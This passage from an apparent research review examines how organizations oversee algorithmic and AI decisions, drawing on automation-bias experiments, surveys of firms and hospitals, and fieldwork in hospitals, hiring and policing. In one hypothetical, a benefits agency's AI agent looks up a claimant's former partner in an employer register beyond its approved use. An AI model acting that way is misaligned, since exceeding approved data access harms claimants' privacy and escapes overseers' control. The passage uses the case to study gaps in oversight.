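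Other studies have found automation bias, but results vary, partly because the studies used different kinds of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online participants a task they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find the bias all gave experts a task that fitted their own work. Three studies with similarly realistic conditions found a much weaker bias.

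Reviewers who are short of time may fail to correct an algorithm's errors even if they have expertise and realistic expectations of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favorable attitude to AI. An agency can create the first condition with a form that requires one click to accept a score but a written explanation to reject it.

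How the system is described can matter too. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 human resources and finance managers 20 minutes to find errors in up to five documents. Some managers read that an AI tool had drafted the documents, some that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and some that a human employee called Alex had. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could score each manager's accuracy from 0 to 1, combining the share of errors she caught with the share of her flags that were correct.

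Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference on any main outcome. It did make a significant difference among managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on an organization or workflow chart. For them, the AI-employee label lowered the average score by 0.07, from 0.44 with the AI-tool label, and raised requests for a second review by 22 percentage points, from 50 percent. These managers also assigned 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves. When something goes wrong, one manager's colleagues already ask why an agent named Kevin made a mistake, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

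This subgroup result calls for more caution than the average result because Wiles and colleagues randomized the label but not which organizations had put AI on their charts. They found no sign that company size, industry or the managers' own use of AI explained the pattern, but some other difference between the organizations might.

Their experiment also shows that reviewers respond strongly to the price of asking for help. In the comparison group, 98 percent requested another review when it was free. Only 45 percent did so under a payment scheme that rewarded the request if they had missed most of the errors and penalized it if they had caught most of them. A rule that lets reviewers refer difficult cases upward could therefore produce very many referrals or very few, depending on who bears the cost.

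Reviewers who often reject an algorithm's recommendations do not necessarily make better decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges in one experiment followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. In a separate study of 62 judges, some made better decisions than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant details that it had not. Others gave weight to uninformative facts, such as an out-of-state address, and did worse. An organization would want the first group to override the algorithm more often and the second group less often, so a single target for all staff cannot achieve both.

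### Rules that rely on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can oversee the algorithms, but the evidence suggests that they cannot do so reliably. Second, having a formal reviewer can give agencies a false sense of security about adopting questionable algorithms, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. By this argument, requiring human review may lead agencies to delegate more than they otherwise would.

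The experiments only partly support the first criticism. The civil servants Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested did not automatically defer to a prediction that other evidence contradicted, but the researchers had given them that evidence. A benefits officer with three hours for each file may have to look for it. Green himself has cited tight schedules and heavy caseloads as reasons why oversight fails, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025).

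Green's second criticism is about how organizations and legislators use the reviewer's presence, which no experiment on individual reviewers can measure. His proposed remedy, which is easier to test, would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm. An agency could get that evidence by planting errors, as Wiles and colleagues did, provided its own investigators checked the files under normal time pressure.

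Human review is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy, both in the White House's framework and in state legislation (Spatola, 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*).

### What the participants did not face

Most of these experiments observe one person making one kind of choice, usually in less than an hour. That is too short to show whether a reviewer who checks her first ten files carefully still does so after six months, which is the kind of drift an organization would most like to detect. It is also too short for a manager to learn that a vendor has changed the model.

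Participants in these experiments decide without a budget, a superior or an existing contract. They cannot send a system back for changes, narrow its mandate or ask the legal department for an opinion. If the model fails, they lose a dollar or a raffle ticket. An official who relied on a failed model might face a lawsuit or a parliamentary inquiry. That prospect could lead her to check the model's score more carefully, or to follow it to avoid blame. Researchers can learn little from laboratory payments about which effect would prevail. Experiments on whether people follow advice also cannot explain why an organization bought the advice.

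Experiments inside organizations avoid some of these problems. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Adding suggested completion dates, which the researchers randomized separately, increased it by about 4 points. Because the analysts were working on real cases for their actual superiors, this is much better evidence of how delegation affects an agency's work than experiments that pay participants a bonus for guessing airline traffic. It does not show whether the agency would choose to use the algorithm, since managers might accept a few more late cases if they spent less time assigning them.

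## Surveys of managers and firms

Managers who answer employer surveys work with real budgets, contracts and superiors, unlike most participants in experiments. Three large surveys covered accountability or testing as well as adoption. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed employers about algorithmic management. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance, have surveyed financial firms about AI four times. The American Hospital Association asked US hospitals about predictive models in 2023 and 2024.

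### Fifteen tools in six countries

*Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) analyzes the OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The respondents were mid-level managers, apparently one per firm. An OECD policy brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, describes the data as representative.

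Managers reported whether their firms provided any of 15 kinds of tool. Four kinds instruct workers by allocating schedules, activities or clients, or by explaining how to do a task. Seven monitor workers' hours, speed, location, fatigue, health and safety, the content or tone of their calls and emails, and whether they finish their work. The other four evaluate workers by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or ranking them on a leaderboard.

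| Share of managers whose firms provide the tools | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| Four European countries, average | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

More than three-quarters of the US managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools. European firms were about half as likely to use software to evaluate workers as to instruct or monitor them. Across all six countries, 14 percent of firms had tools to penalize poor performance and 23 percent had tools to reward good performance. Firms may hesitate to let software penalize people, but the OECD notes that regulation and negotiation with workers could also explain such differences.

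Managers gave cost as the main reason for not adopting any of the tools. In Europe and Japan, staff resistance came second and concern for workers third, while in the US a lack of skills came second. Doubts about whether the tools worked were not among these leading reasons.

The adoption figures are high partly because the OECD's definition is broad. It covers software that doesn't use AI and software that only collects data about workers, so a digital time clock would probably count. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, compares the OECD's results with two other surveys. The average was 51.3 percent in Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, but in a 2024 European survey of enterprises about workplace risks, only 14.5 percent of firms used algorithmic management. The surveys differed in their respondents, questions and lists of tools. The OECD's 90 percent is therefore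 a poor estimate of how many US firms let software take over a manager's decisions.

### How much the software decides

The OECD counts full and partial automation together, so a shop counts as an adopter whether its software drafts the schedule for a manager to change or sends it straight to staff.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports how 118 firms use AI and how far those uses automate decisions. Fifty-five percent of the uses involved some automated decision-making. Firms classed 24 percent of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software makes a range of decisions while people oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2 percent of all uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

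The regulators published a fourth wave, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, 80 percent of the 105 had deployed agents. The same share used agents to support people's decisions, 46 percent had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement.

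The first 2 percent figure is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms, and a single firm may have one agent or hundreds, so the two figures do not show that autonomy stayed the same between the waves. Use is also concentrated. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) notes that the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43 percent of all systems reported in 2026.

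An agent that follows predefined rules can still have considerable power. If a bank lets an agent freeze any card with a fraud score above 90, the agent settles each case before an employee sees it. But it has no discretion over the rule, so a respondent could accurately report that it has little autonomy. Firms say they keep agents away from some sensitive work. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9 percent expected to use them for any one activity such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

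Sixty percent of managers in the OECD survey said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, which the OECD attributes to more information, greater speed and more autonomy for the managers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a manager gains real authority if software gives her more information about her team, and loses it if she approves recommendations she cannot assess. The survey found signs of the loss as well as the gain, since 27 percent of the managers using the tools reported difficulty following their logic.

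The 60 percent figure is weak evidence that decisions got better, because the managers were rating themselves, and people can badly overrate their own accuracy, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did. US managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase in bias.

### Who is accountable

Nearly two-thirds of managers using algorithmic management had observed at least one of the problems the OECD asked about. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28 percent), followed by inadequate protection of workers' health and difficulty understanding the software's logic (27 percent each). Concerns were most widespread in the United States, where firms also used the most tools.

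Accountability looks more orderly when organizations describe their formal arrangements. In the UK survey of 2024, 84 percent of firms using AI had at least one person accountable for their overall AI framework. When the regulators asked who was accountable for particular uses and their outputs, 72 percent of firms named executive leadership, 64 percent named developers and data scientists, and 57 percent named the business staff who used the system. Firms could give several answers, and most named at least three people or bodies.

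US hospitals also divide up responsibility for evaluating predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74 percent of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group accountable for evaluating it. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for such models, 60 percent named department heads, 55 percent named a senior executive and 41 percent named IT staff. Only 3 percent named none of the groups listed.

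Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. That works if each group checks something different, but not if each relies on the others, as superiors may in Aghion and Tirole's model. Counting the accountable bodies does not show whether they check different things or rely on each other, or whether any of them could stop a system.

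The questions also concern different duties. A hospital's committee may be accountable for testing a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate, while nobody has settled who is accountable when a doctor discharges a patient with a misleadingly low risk score. The person accountable for a system also may not have approved it, as when an executive inherits responsibility for software that her predecessor bought.

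The respondents' positions probably explain part of the contrast between the OECD's results and those of the other two surveys. The hospital association sought the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer, while the OECD surveyed mid-level managers, who may never have met the people who approved their tools. A store manager who receives schedules from software chosen at headquarters could call accountability unclear either because nobody is accountable or because nobody told her who is. Her answer would be useful in either case, since she has to report mistakes to somebody, but it would be poor evidence of how headquarters chose the software.

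Decisions made at headquarters can also distort the hospital figures. The share of hospitals using predictive AI to simplify or automate billing rose from 36 to 61 percent in a year. Chang and colleagues attribute the large changes in hospitals' use of third-party and self-developed AI partly to adoption by whole hospital systems. If a system with 40 hospitals adopts a billing model, the survey may record 40 adoptions from a single decision.

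### What hospitals and banks test

Of the three surveys, the hospital survey has the most specific questions about testing. Hospitals report what share of their predictive models have been evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system. This matters because a model that worked well on the vendor's patients may work less well on others. Hospitals report separately on accuracy and on bias, such as whether a model wrongly flags patients of one race more often than those of another. If a clinic double-books patients flagged as likely to miss their appointments, those wrongly flagged will wait longer.

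In Health Affairs, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 2023 survey answers, which came from 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. About 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had evaluated their models locally for accuracy and 44 percent for bias.

Some of the other 56 percent had also checked models for bias. In Chang and colleagues' breakdown of the same year's answers, 44 percent of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for bias and another 29 percent had evaluated some or a few, so Nong and colleagues' figure seems to count only the first group. By 2024, the share evaluating all or most of their models had risen to 57 percent for bias and 71 percent for accuracy. Fifty-eight percent evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after putting them into use.

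The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their predictive AI models for accuracy rose from 66 to 76 percent among those belonging to larger systems, but fell from 44 to 41 percent among independent hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test locally than those using models from the vendor of their electronic health records. Yet about 80 percent of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor. Hospitals without data scientists are the least able to check a vendor's claims, though they have the most reason to worry about them.

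UK financial firms have a similar problem with vendors. In 2024, 46 percent of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they had, while 34 percent said they understood them completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. In the 2026 wave, according to Wraight, 77 percent of firms reported deep knowledge of systems they had developed themselves, but only 24 percent reported it for third-party systems, and 81 percent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Among systems that firms rated as having high materiality, meaning a large potential impact on customers or the business, the third-party share rose from 35 to 53 percent in two years. Banks have long-standing rules for validating models, but 54 percent of respondents said it was difficult to apply such principles to vendors' models.

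None of these figures measures what happened after a bad test result. A hospital that finds its model biased and keeps using it gives the same answer as one that withdraws the model. The hospital association's questions about accuracy and bias also don't distinguish evaluations done before launch, when they could have affected approval, from those done months later.

### Policies are more common than checks

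Nearly 90 percent of managers in the OECD survey said their firms had at least one measure to govern algorithmic management. The measures listed included impact assessments, regular audits, guidelines, an ethics officer or board, a complaints channel and consultation with workers. Guidelines were the most common, and a firm with guidelines but no audits would count toward the 90 percent. Almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives.

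The OECD calls the result encouraging but says more research should assess how well these measures work. In *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, calls the adoption rates alarming and the protections inadequate. The survey cannot settle their disagreement because managers reported which measures existed, but nobody inspected them.

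UK financial firms are also more likely to report having AI policies than checking their systems. In 2026, 94 percent of those completing the full survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Those checks are the most likely to reveal drift, such as staff no longer questioning a system's output, which a bank can't detect through a policy written before launch.

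Even these figures may make the sector look better than it is. Participation in the 2026 survey was voluntary (Whittaker, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), and firms with weak controls had less reason to take part. Respondents were also answering their own regulators. The published results are anonymous, but in the 2024 report the regulators thanked the supervisors of the surveyed firms for their help, so a firm might have hesitated to admit that nobody checked its models. But a regulated firm takes a risk by giving its supervisor a false answer, so these answers may be more reliable than those in an ordinary business survey.

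The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work, contact with the industry and trials of AI systems. A media alert carried by Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, summarizes the FCA's findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Because the FCA paper collects examples, it can't show how many firms have these faults. But it suggests that firms can have written policies, as a high share in the survey do, and still have poor control in practice.

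Some respondents don't know whether anyone has tested their systems. In the 2024 hospital survey, 15 percent of hospitals using predictive AI answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21 percent about bias and 18 percent about evaluation after launch. These answers appear to account for most of the hospitals that did not report testing, so very few said that they had tested nothing. About half of the hospitals contacted did not respond to the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for differences in size, ownership and location, but the weights cannot correct for hospitals that did not respond because they had no testing to report.

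## Interviews and fieldwork inside organizations

Surveys can show how many organizations tested a system, but to follow how officials argued about a bad result, researchers need to interview them or sit in on their meetings. That requires the organization's consent. Kawakami and colleagues looked for US state, city and county agencies that were using AI in human services, had considered it or had abandoned it. They wrote to leaders at 19 agencies, and three took part. They interviewed 16 people at those three agencies: six agency leaders, six researchers and developers, two frontline managers and two frontline workers. Their contacts at each agency largely determined whom they met. The researchers suspect that these agencies had thought harder about AI than most. If so, agencies that refused or never replied may have worse problems.

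### Who could stop a project

One agency had built a tool that scored the risk in reports of possible child maltreatment, to help staff decide which ones to pursue. A director stopped it before launch. Child services had once called in her own family, when she was a teenage parent from a minority group, and she assumed that the algorithm would not have helped her. The manager of the development team told the researchers that it would have rated her case as extremely low risk. The story comes from this manager, whose tool she had stopped, and the paper doesn't report any test of whether either of them was right.

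This director apparently did not trust the developers' aims enough to defer to them, and her formal authority allowed her to end the project. Several leaders and developers said winning over other leaders was among their biggest challenges, because successive leaders at the same agency had held opposite views of AI. Whether a tool is approved may therefore depend on who is in charge at the time.

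Analysts with doubts had less power. One researcher had warned colleagues for years that the agency chose outcomes it cared about, such as federal targets, over outcomes that mattered to the families it served. The researcher said people were tired of hearing it. By contrast, the analysts' role was growing at the institution studied in *Navigating Power Dynamics in the Public Sector*.

### Convincing the staff

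Most of the leaders and developers wanted their agencies to use more AI, and they tended to treat frontline caseworkers' doubts as misunderstandings. They thought the caseworkers feared for their jobs or had picked up strange ideas about algorithms from the media, so they tried to change the caseworkers' minds. One developer hoped to measure the accuracy and fairness of the caseworkers' own decisions, to show them that they too were following a kind of algorithm.

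The frontline workers had other worries. One pointed out that a score is only as good as the records behind it, which different offices fill in differently, and that somebody has to enter and check all that data. The worker resented hearing that staff only had to push a button. A researcher noticed the same extra work at another agency. The developers there wanted the system to fill in the fields automatically, but they couldn't change the data-entry software because they didn't control it.

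Inconsistent records are a reason to doubt the scores, and whoever approves the tool needs to know about them beforehand. A leader who mistakes an objection about the records for fear of job losses will try to reassure staff with a presentation.

Pilots did not reliably reveal such problems. One frontline worker said that colleagues in a pilot ran the tool without really assessing it. Perhaps they were afraid of insulting the developers, had no time, or did not understand what feedback the developers wanted. A director may therefore learn very little from a report that staff piloted a tool without complaint. The frontline staff wanted to be involved earlier, when the agency decides what the model should predict and whether workers may depart from its advice. But only four of the 16 interviewees were frontline staff, so the study is much better evidence of what leaders believed about caseworkers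 than of what caseworkers in general think.

### Vendors, courts and the people affected

Leaders who could overrule their own staff had much less power over outside vendors. One city used a vendor's AI tool to assess the condition of its roads, and a council member noticed that the scores directed investment toward some of the wealthiest neighborhoods. When the city asked why, the vendor refused to explain because the information was proprietary. The official who described this had learned to word contracts more carefully, but also feared that a company facing strict terms would sell to someone else.

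Courts influenced projects even without a ruling. Attorneys had advised some leaders and developers against building a new decision tool because its output might be used against the agency in a lawsuit. A frontline worker who had piloted a tool for deciding when children could return home feared that a lawyer might tell the judge that the agency's own score favored reunification, even though caseworkers knew of violence or drug use in the home. If that happened, a score approved as advice to caseworkers would become evidence in court, and the agency could do little about it. One interviewee's agency attached a note explaining what its scores did and did not mean.

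The manager who had lost the child-welfare tool tried to stay away from attorneys, saying they considered the risks and never the benefit to families. People proposing a system can easily avoid a legal check if it happens only when they request it.

The people these tools scored rarely had a say. One agency got comments from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had experienced foster care. Staff at another wanted something similar but did not know whom to invite, how to pay them, or how to arrange meetings outside office hours. A leader doubted that people without technical training could follow the discussion, and some staff worried that technical colleagues would not take them seriously. Kawakami and colleagues also point to a lack of formal incentives to involve them. Directors, vendors and lawyers could hold up a project, but nothing in these accounts suggests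 that a project stopped because families had not been consulted.

### What a high accuracy score meant at one hospital

The agency interviews contain little about how leaders judged whether a tool worked. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital, watching 23 managers, themselves radiologists, make this judgment about AI tools. The researchers sat in on 31 meetings about the tools and followed five of them through the whole evaluation.

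The managers started with the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient labeled as ill in the test data than to a randomly chosen patient labeled as healthy. A tool with an AUC of 1 ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, and a tool with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. Developers reported an AUC of 0.989 for a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, and 0.93 for one that finds breast cancer on mammograms, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists achieved.

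The AUC depends entirely on the labels. AI developers call these labels the "ground truth", meaning the answers they treat as correct when training and testing a model. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, a position paper on the term, quotes a definition from remote sensing, where ground truth is information measured on the ground rather than interpreted from distant images. But in radiology, the label is often a radiologist's interpretation of an image.

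In an invented example, a tool scores eight patients' scans for cancer. A radiologist has labeled the same scans, and biopsies later show who had cancer.

| Patient | Tool's score | Radiologist's label | Biopsy result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | cancer | cancer |
| B | 80 | cancer | no cancer |
| C | 70 | cancer | cancer |
| D | 60 | no cancer | no cancer |
| E | 50 | cancer | cancer |
| F | 40 | no cancer | no cancer |
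| G | 30 | no cancer | cancer |
| H | 20 | no cancer | no cancer |

The radiologist labeled four patients as ill and four as healthy, which makes 16 pairs. The tool orders 15 of them correctly, and its only mistake is ranking D above E, so its AUC is 15 ÷ 16, or about 0.94. It orders only 10 of the 16 pairs correctly when judged against the biopsies, which lowers its AUC to about 0.63. The radiologist got two patients wrong, B and G, and the tool made the same mistakes. That can easily happen if it learned from scans labeled by similar radiologists, who may all mistake a certain scar for a tumor.

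Poor labels can also make a good tool look worse than it is. Suppose a second tool gives a score of 100 to the four patients who have cancer and 0 to the others. It is right every time, but its AUC against the radiologist's labels is only 0.75, counting ties as half. A hospital that chose the tool with the higher AUC would buy the worse one.

The managers at the hospital checked who had produced the labels, and trusted labels from experienced specialists more than those from students. They then ran pilots on their own patients, and all five tools performed worse than they had hoped. In one image, the tool for outlining brain tumors included half the scalp. When the managers looked for explanations, they found that the radiologists who read scans for the mammogram tool's study had not looked at the patients' earlier images. The developers wanted the radiologists and the software to work from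 the same information, but a radiologist who read a real patient's scan without looking at the earlier images would be committing malpractice.

The pilots had the same weakness as the developers' tests, because the hospital also used its own experts' opinions as the correct answers. Those experts disagreed about bone age and about where a tumor ends. The hospital's labels for the mammogram tool were arguably worse than the developers', because the developers had used biopsy results while the hospital relied on a single radiologist's judgment for most cases. A poor pilot result therefore did not prove that a tool was wrong.

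Three of the five tools still moved forward. The managers had so little faith in their existing way of measuring brain tumors that one said "almost anything would be an improvement". They took a similar view of their method for assessing bone age. The chest X-ray tool only moved urgent cases up the queue, so they could tolerate false alarms, and the department chair had already approved it. The two breast-cancer tools stalled because nobody could say what benefit would justify the risk of errors, and one of them required extra work on each scan. The decisions depended more on how bad the current method was and the consequences of an error than on any accuracy figure.

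These managers could question the labels because they did the same work as the people who had produced them. A purchasing committee without a radiologist could easily have accepted the 0.989 figure without questioning the labels. The hypothetical benefits agency has a similar problem, since its fraud software learns from past investigators' findings. If those investigators rarely looked into certain kinds of fraud, a high AUC would mostly show that the software overlooks the same kinds.

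### A hiring algorithm and its exceptions

Employers have even less to check a prediction against than doctors, who can confirm some diagnoses with a biopsy. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of a hiring model that learns from past candidates labeled "good" or "not good". There is no comparable test to confirm those labels.

Developers may hope to avoid the problem by finding patterns in data without relying on recruiters' opinions. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) follows a team over two years as it built a hiring system for a large international organization. The developers at first wanted to exclude the hiring experts. But the system had to be useful to those experts, and the developers went back and forth before settling on a practice that combined patterns in the data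 with the experts' knowledge. Bovens and Zouridis expected discretion to pass to a system's designers, but these designers had to share it with the hiring experts.

Once such a system is in use, authority can also shift among the people around it. *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes a multinational, under the pseudonym MultiCo, that received more than 10,000 applications a year for about 100 trainee positions. Its human resources (HR) department wanted to reduce bias and bought an assessment based on computer games. To build the algorithm, the company had 40 top-performing employees and more than 350 candidates play the games. The algorithm then scored later applicants on how closely their traits matched those of the top performers. A score of 95 percent therefore meant that an applicant closely resembled employees with good appraisals, but it did not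 directly measure the applicant's chance of doing well.

The pilot found that assessors preferred extraverted candidates, although the company's top performers were less extraverted than its average employee. HR took this as proof of human bias and kept citing it to managers. The finding was a reasonable criticism of the old process, but it did not show that the algorithm would choose better. Because the company had identified its top performers by their appraisals, the new standard still depended partly on managers' opinions.

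HR kept a person involved at every stage. In practice, recruiters met weekly and rejected candidates who scored below a fixed threshold calculated by the data team. The threshold soon proved too rigid. The company's management program in Germany attracted so many applicants that recruiters could demand 85 percent, but recruiters for a less popular British program could not be so choosy. Recruiters also let through candidates who had missed the cutoff by a point. The HR manager worried that these exceptions made the process unfair and asked the data team for new thresholds that would stay fixed for a whole recruitment cycle.

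Managers in the business lost the most authority. A sales manager wanted to hire his intern, who had already done the job well, but the intern had scored 30 percent and HR would not make an exception. Senior managers still made the final hiring decision, but they could choose only from candidates who had passed the earlier stages. HR now decided when the score was binding, and the data team set the threshold and recommended how to use it.

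Later, the company found that human assessors had rejected some candidates with scores of 92 percent. It had also offered a job to someone the algorithm would have rejected, who reached the later stages only because recruiters had not applied the algorithm to everyone. The HR manager asked whether the algorithm worked, while the head of the data team asked whether the human assessors were judging candidates well. Comparing the two sets of judgments could not show which was better, because each side used its own as the standard. The company would have needed to hire some candidates whom one side had rejected and see how they performed.

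### Police staff who replaced the predictions

The score at MultiCo remained influential even though people argued about it, but an algorithm used by the Dutch police lost most of its influence without its official users noticing. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on 31 months of fieldwork on this system, which predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. Police managers were supposed to use the predictions to deploy their officers, but they had little interest in the software. Explaining its output fell to intelligence officers, low-status back-office staff who had previously looked up records for colleagues.

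At first these officers forwarded everything. They had to make 168 selections from a menu to compile the weekly list, and the managers found it too long to use. The officers then asked the data scientists why the system flagged particular places. The data scientists gave them a list of the variables, but it did not show which ones mattered for a given prediction. When an intelligence officer reported that the system was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist replied that the place was a parking area.

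The intelligence officers used police records and their own judgment to edit the predictions. They cut the weekly list from about 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, and removed predictions that made no sense to them. They added explanations, such as poor locks in the area, and sometimes the names of possible suspects. The managers liked the edited predictions much better. Burglaries at the station fell by 47 percent in a year, and the managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, although the researchers note that criminals may have been moving to other kinds of crime. The officers got a regular place in management meetings.

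Eventually they built their own spreadsheet tool, which summarized past crimes but made no predictions. They trusted it more than the algorithm because they could see how it worked, and they consulted the algorithm mainly to confirm what they already thought. Their head of department advised against bothering the police managers with these choices. The managers saw a single slide with a short recommendation and usually followed it.

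The police managers kept their formal authority, but much of the real authority passed to the intelligence officers, because the officers knew more and the managers did not want to check. A survey of the managers and a measure of their override rate would both have been misleading. The survey would have recorded that the station used predictive policing, and the override rate would have been low because the managers rejected almost none of the advice they received. But the intelligence officers had already discarded most of the algorithm's predictions before advising the managers.

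The change also weakened a safeguard. The police had kept data about individuals out of the algorithm to prevent profiling, but that restriction covered only the model's data. When the intelligence officers added suspects' names, the advice that reached the managers could single out individuals again.

An interviewer who had spoken only to the police managers would probably have missed all this, because the managers believed they were using the system. But fieldwork takes so long that each of these studies covers one organization, and the closest observation in the police study took place at a single station. Such studies can show that something happens, such as a hospital proceeding with a tool after a poor pilot, but not how often. An organization that admits an observer for months may also be unusually open or confident. Because the hospital and the multinational appear under pseudonyms,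 outsiders can't check the researchers' accounts against contracts or other records.

### Occasional approval and agents that act all day

The systems in these studies produced scores or images that a person then looked at, whereas an AI agent takes many actions between one meeting and the next. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies could oversee such agents with their existing procedures. They interviewed six officials from six German agencies, all of whom had taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated. The officials described how their agencies approved digital projects in general, and the researchers inferred their conclusions about agents from these accounts.

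In these agencies, separate units or individuals were responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and could veto a project. Project teams went to them when, for example, a project started, used a new kind of data, moved from a trial to internal use or gained a feature. Oversight generally ended after approval. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI specifically.

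The vetoes influenced project teams before anyone used them. Officials described the relationship between project teams and these units as adversarial, and some reported reducing a project's scope or censoring themselves before asking for approval. This may keep risky ideas out of an agency, but it also means reviewers see proposals written to get past them and may never hear what the team hopes to add later.

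With an agent, the event that should trigger a new approval can be hard to spot. Suppose the benefits agency has an AI agent complete housing claims with missing documents, and the privacy officer approves its access to the claims database and an employer register. The agent then looks up a claimant's former partner in the register because that might explain a gap in the file. This is a new use of the data, but nobody asks the privacy officer to approve it because nobody has started a project or added a feature. The officer could hardly review every action either. If the agent took 400 actions a day and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours a day.

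Schmitz and colleagues conclude that most continuous oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents, with some control staying central. Occasional approval still seems suitable for setting limits on which databases an agent can open, whom it may write to and how much money it may commit, because software can enforce those limits between reviews. It is much less suitable for judging how the agent behaves within the limits, which requires someone who knows the work and sees the agent's actions soon after they happen.

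The officials doubted that their colleagues had time for this. They said that staff outside the digital units generally had low technical skills and often very heavy workloads, and already saw supervising imperfect software as a burden. If an agency makes these employees responsible for an agent without reducing their other work, they will probably approve most of what it does. Some officials reported better experiences with steering teams that brought compliance and project staff together from the start. Schmitz and colleagues recommend more such coordination, and suggest designing oversight tools with the non-technical employees who will use them.

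## How buying a system settles who decides

Most of the AI that US governments use comes from private vendors. Officials therefore often settle what a system may decide, and who can overrule it, when they buy it. They may not notice, because they buy AI under the same rules as school buses and office supplies. When Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven US cities in 2023 and 2024, all seven cities already had AI from vendors, but one employee believed their city had never bought any.

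### The six steps of a full purchase

A full purchase begins when an employee identifies a task that AI might do. Procurement specialists then help write a request for proposals, which sets out what the city needs and invites vendors to bid. Next, employees score the bids. In one city, ten scorers met to compare their results and chose three vendors to give live demonstrations.

Next, the city and the winning vendor negotiate a contract with help from the city's legal staff. Both sides often start from their own templates. The cities' templates covered matters such as data security and data ownership. One specialist also described bargaining over who would pay if somebody sued the city for bias. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that the contract allowed only five support calls. In some cities the council then votes on the contract, while others skip this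 fifth step. Finally, staff start using the system.

Cities differ in who has power over a purchase. In one city, all employees must open a ticket with the IT department before buying software. In another, departments such as the police have long managed their own affairs and can buy technology without consulting IT. An IT specialist who saw a risk in a policing tool could raise it before the purchase in the first city, but might never hear of the tool in the second.

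### What buyers check before they sign

Cost was a major factor in these decisions, and employees recalled several AI systems that their cities had rejected as too expensive. IT reviewers looked at security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other software. These checks suit ordinary software, which buyers generally assume does what its developers programmed it to do, but a model trained on data can run without faults and still be wrong about local cases.

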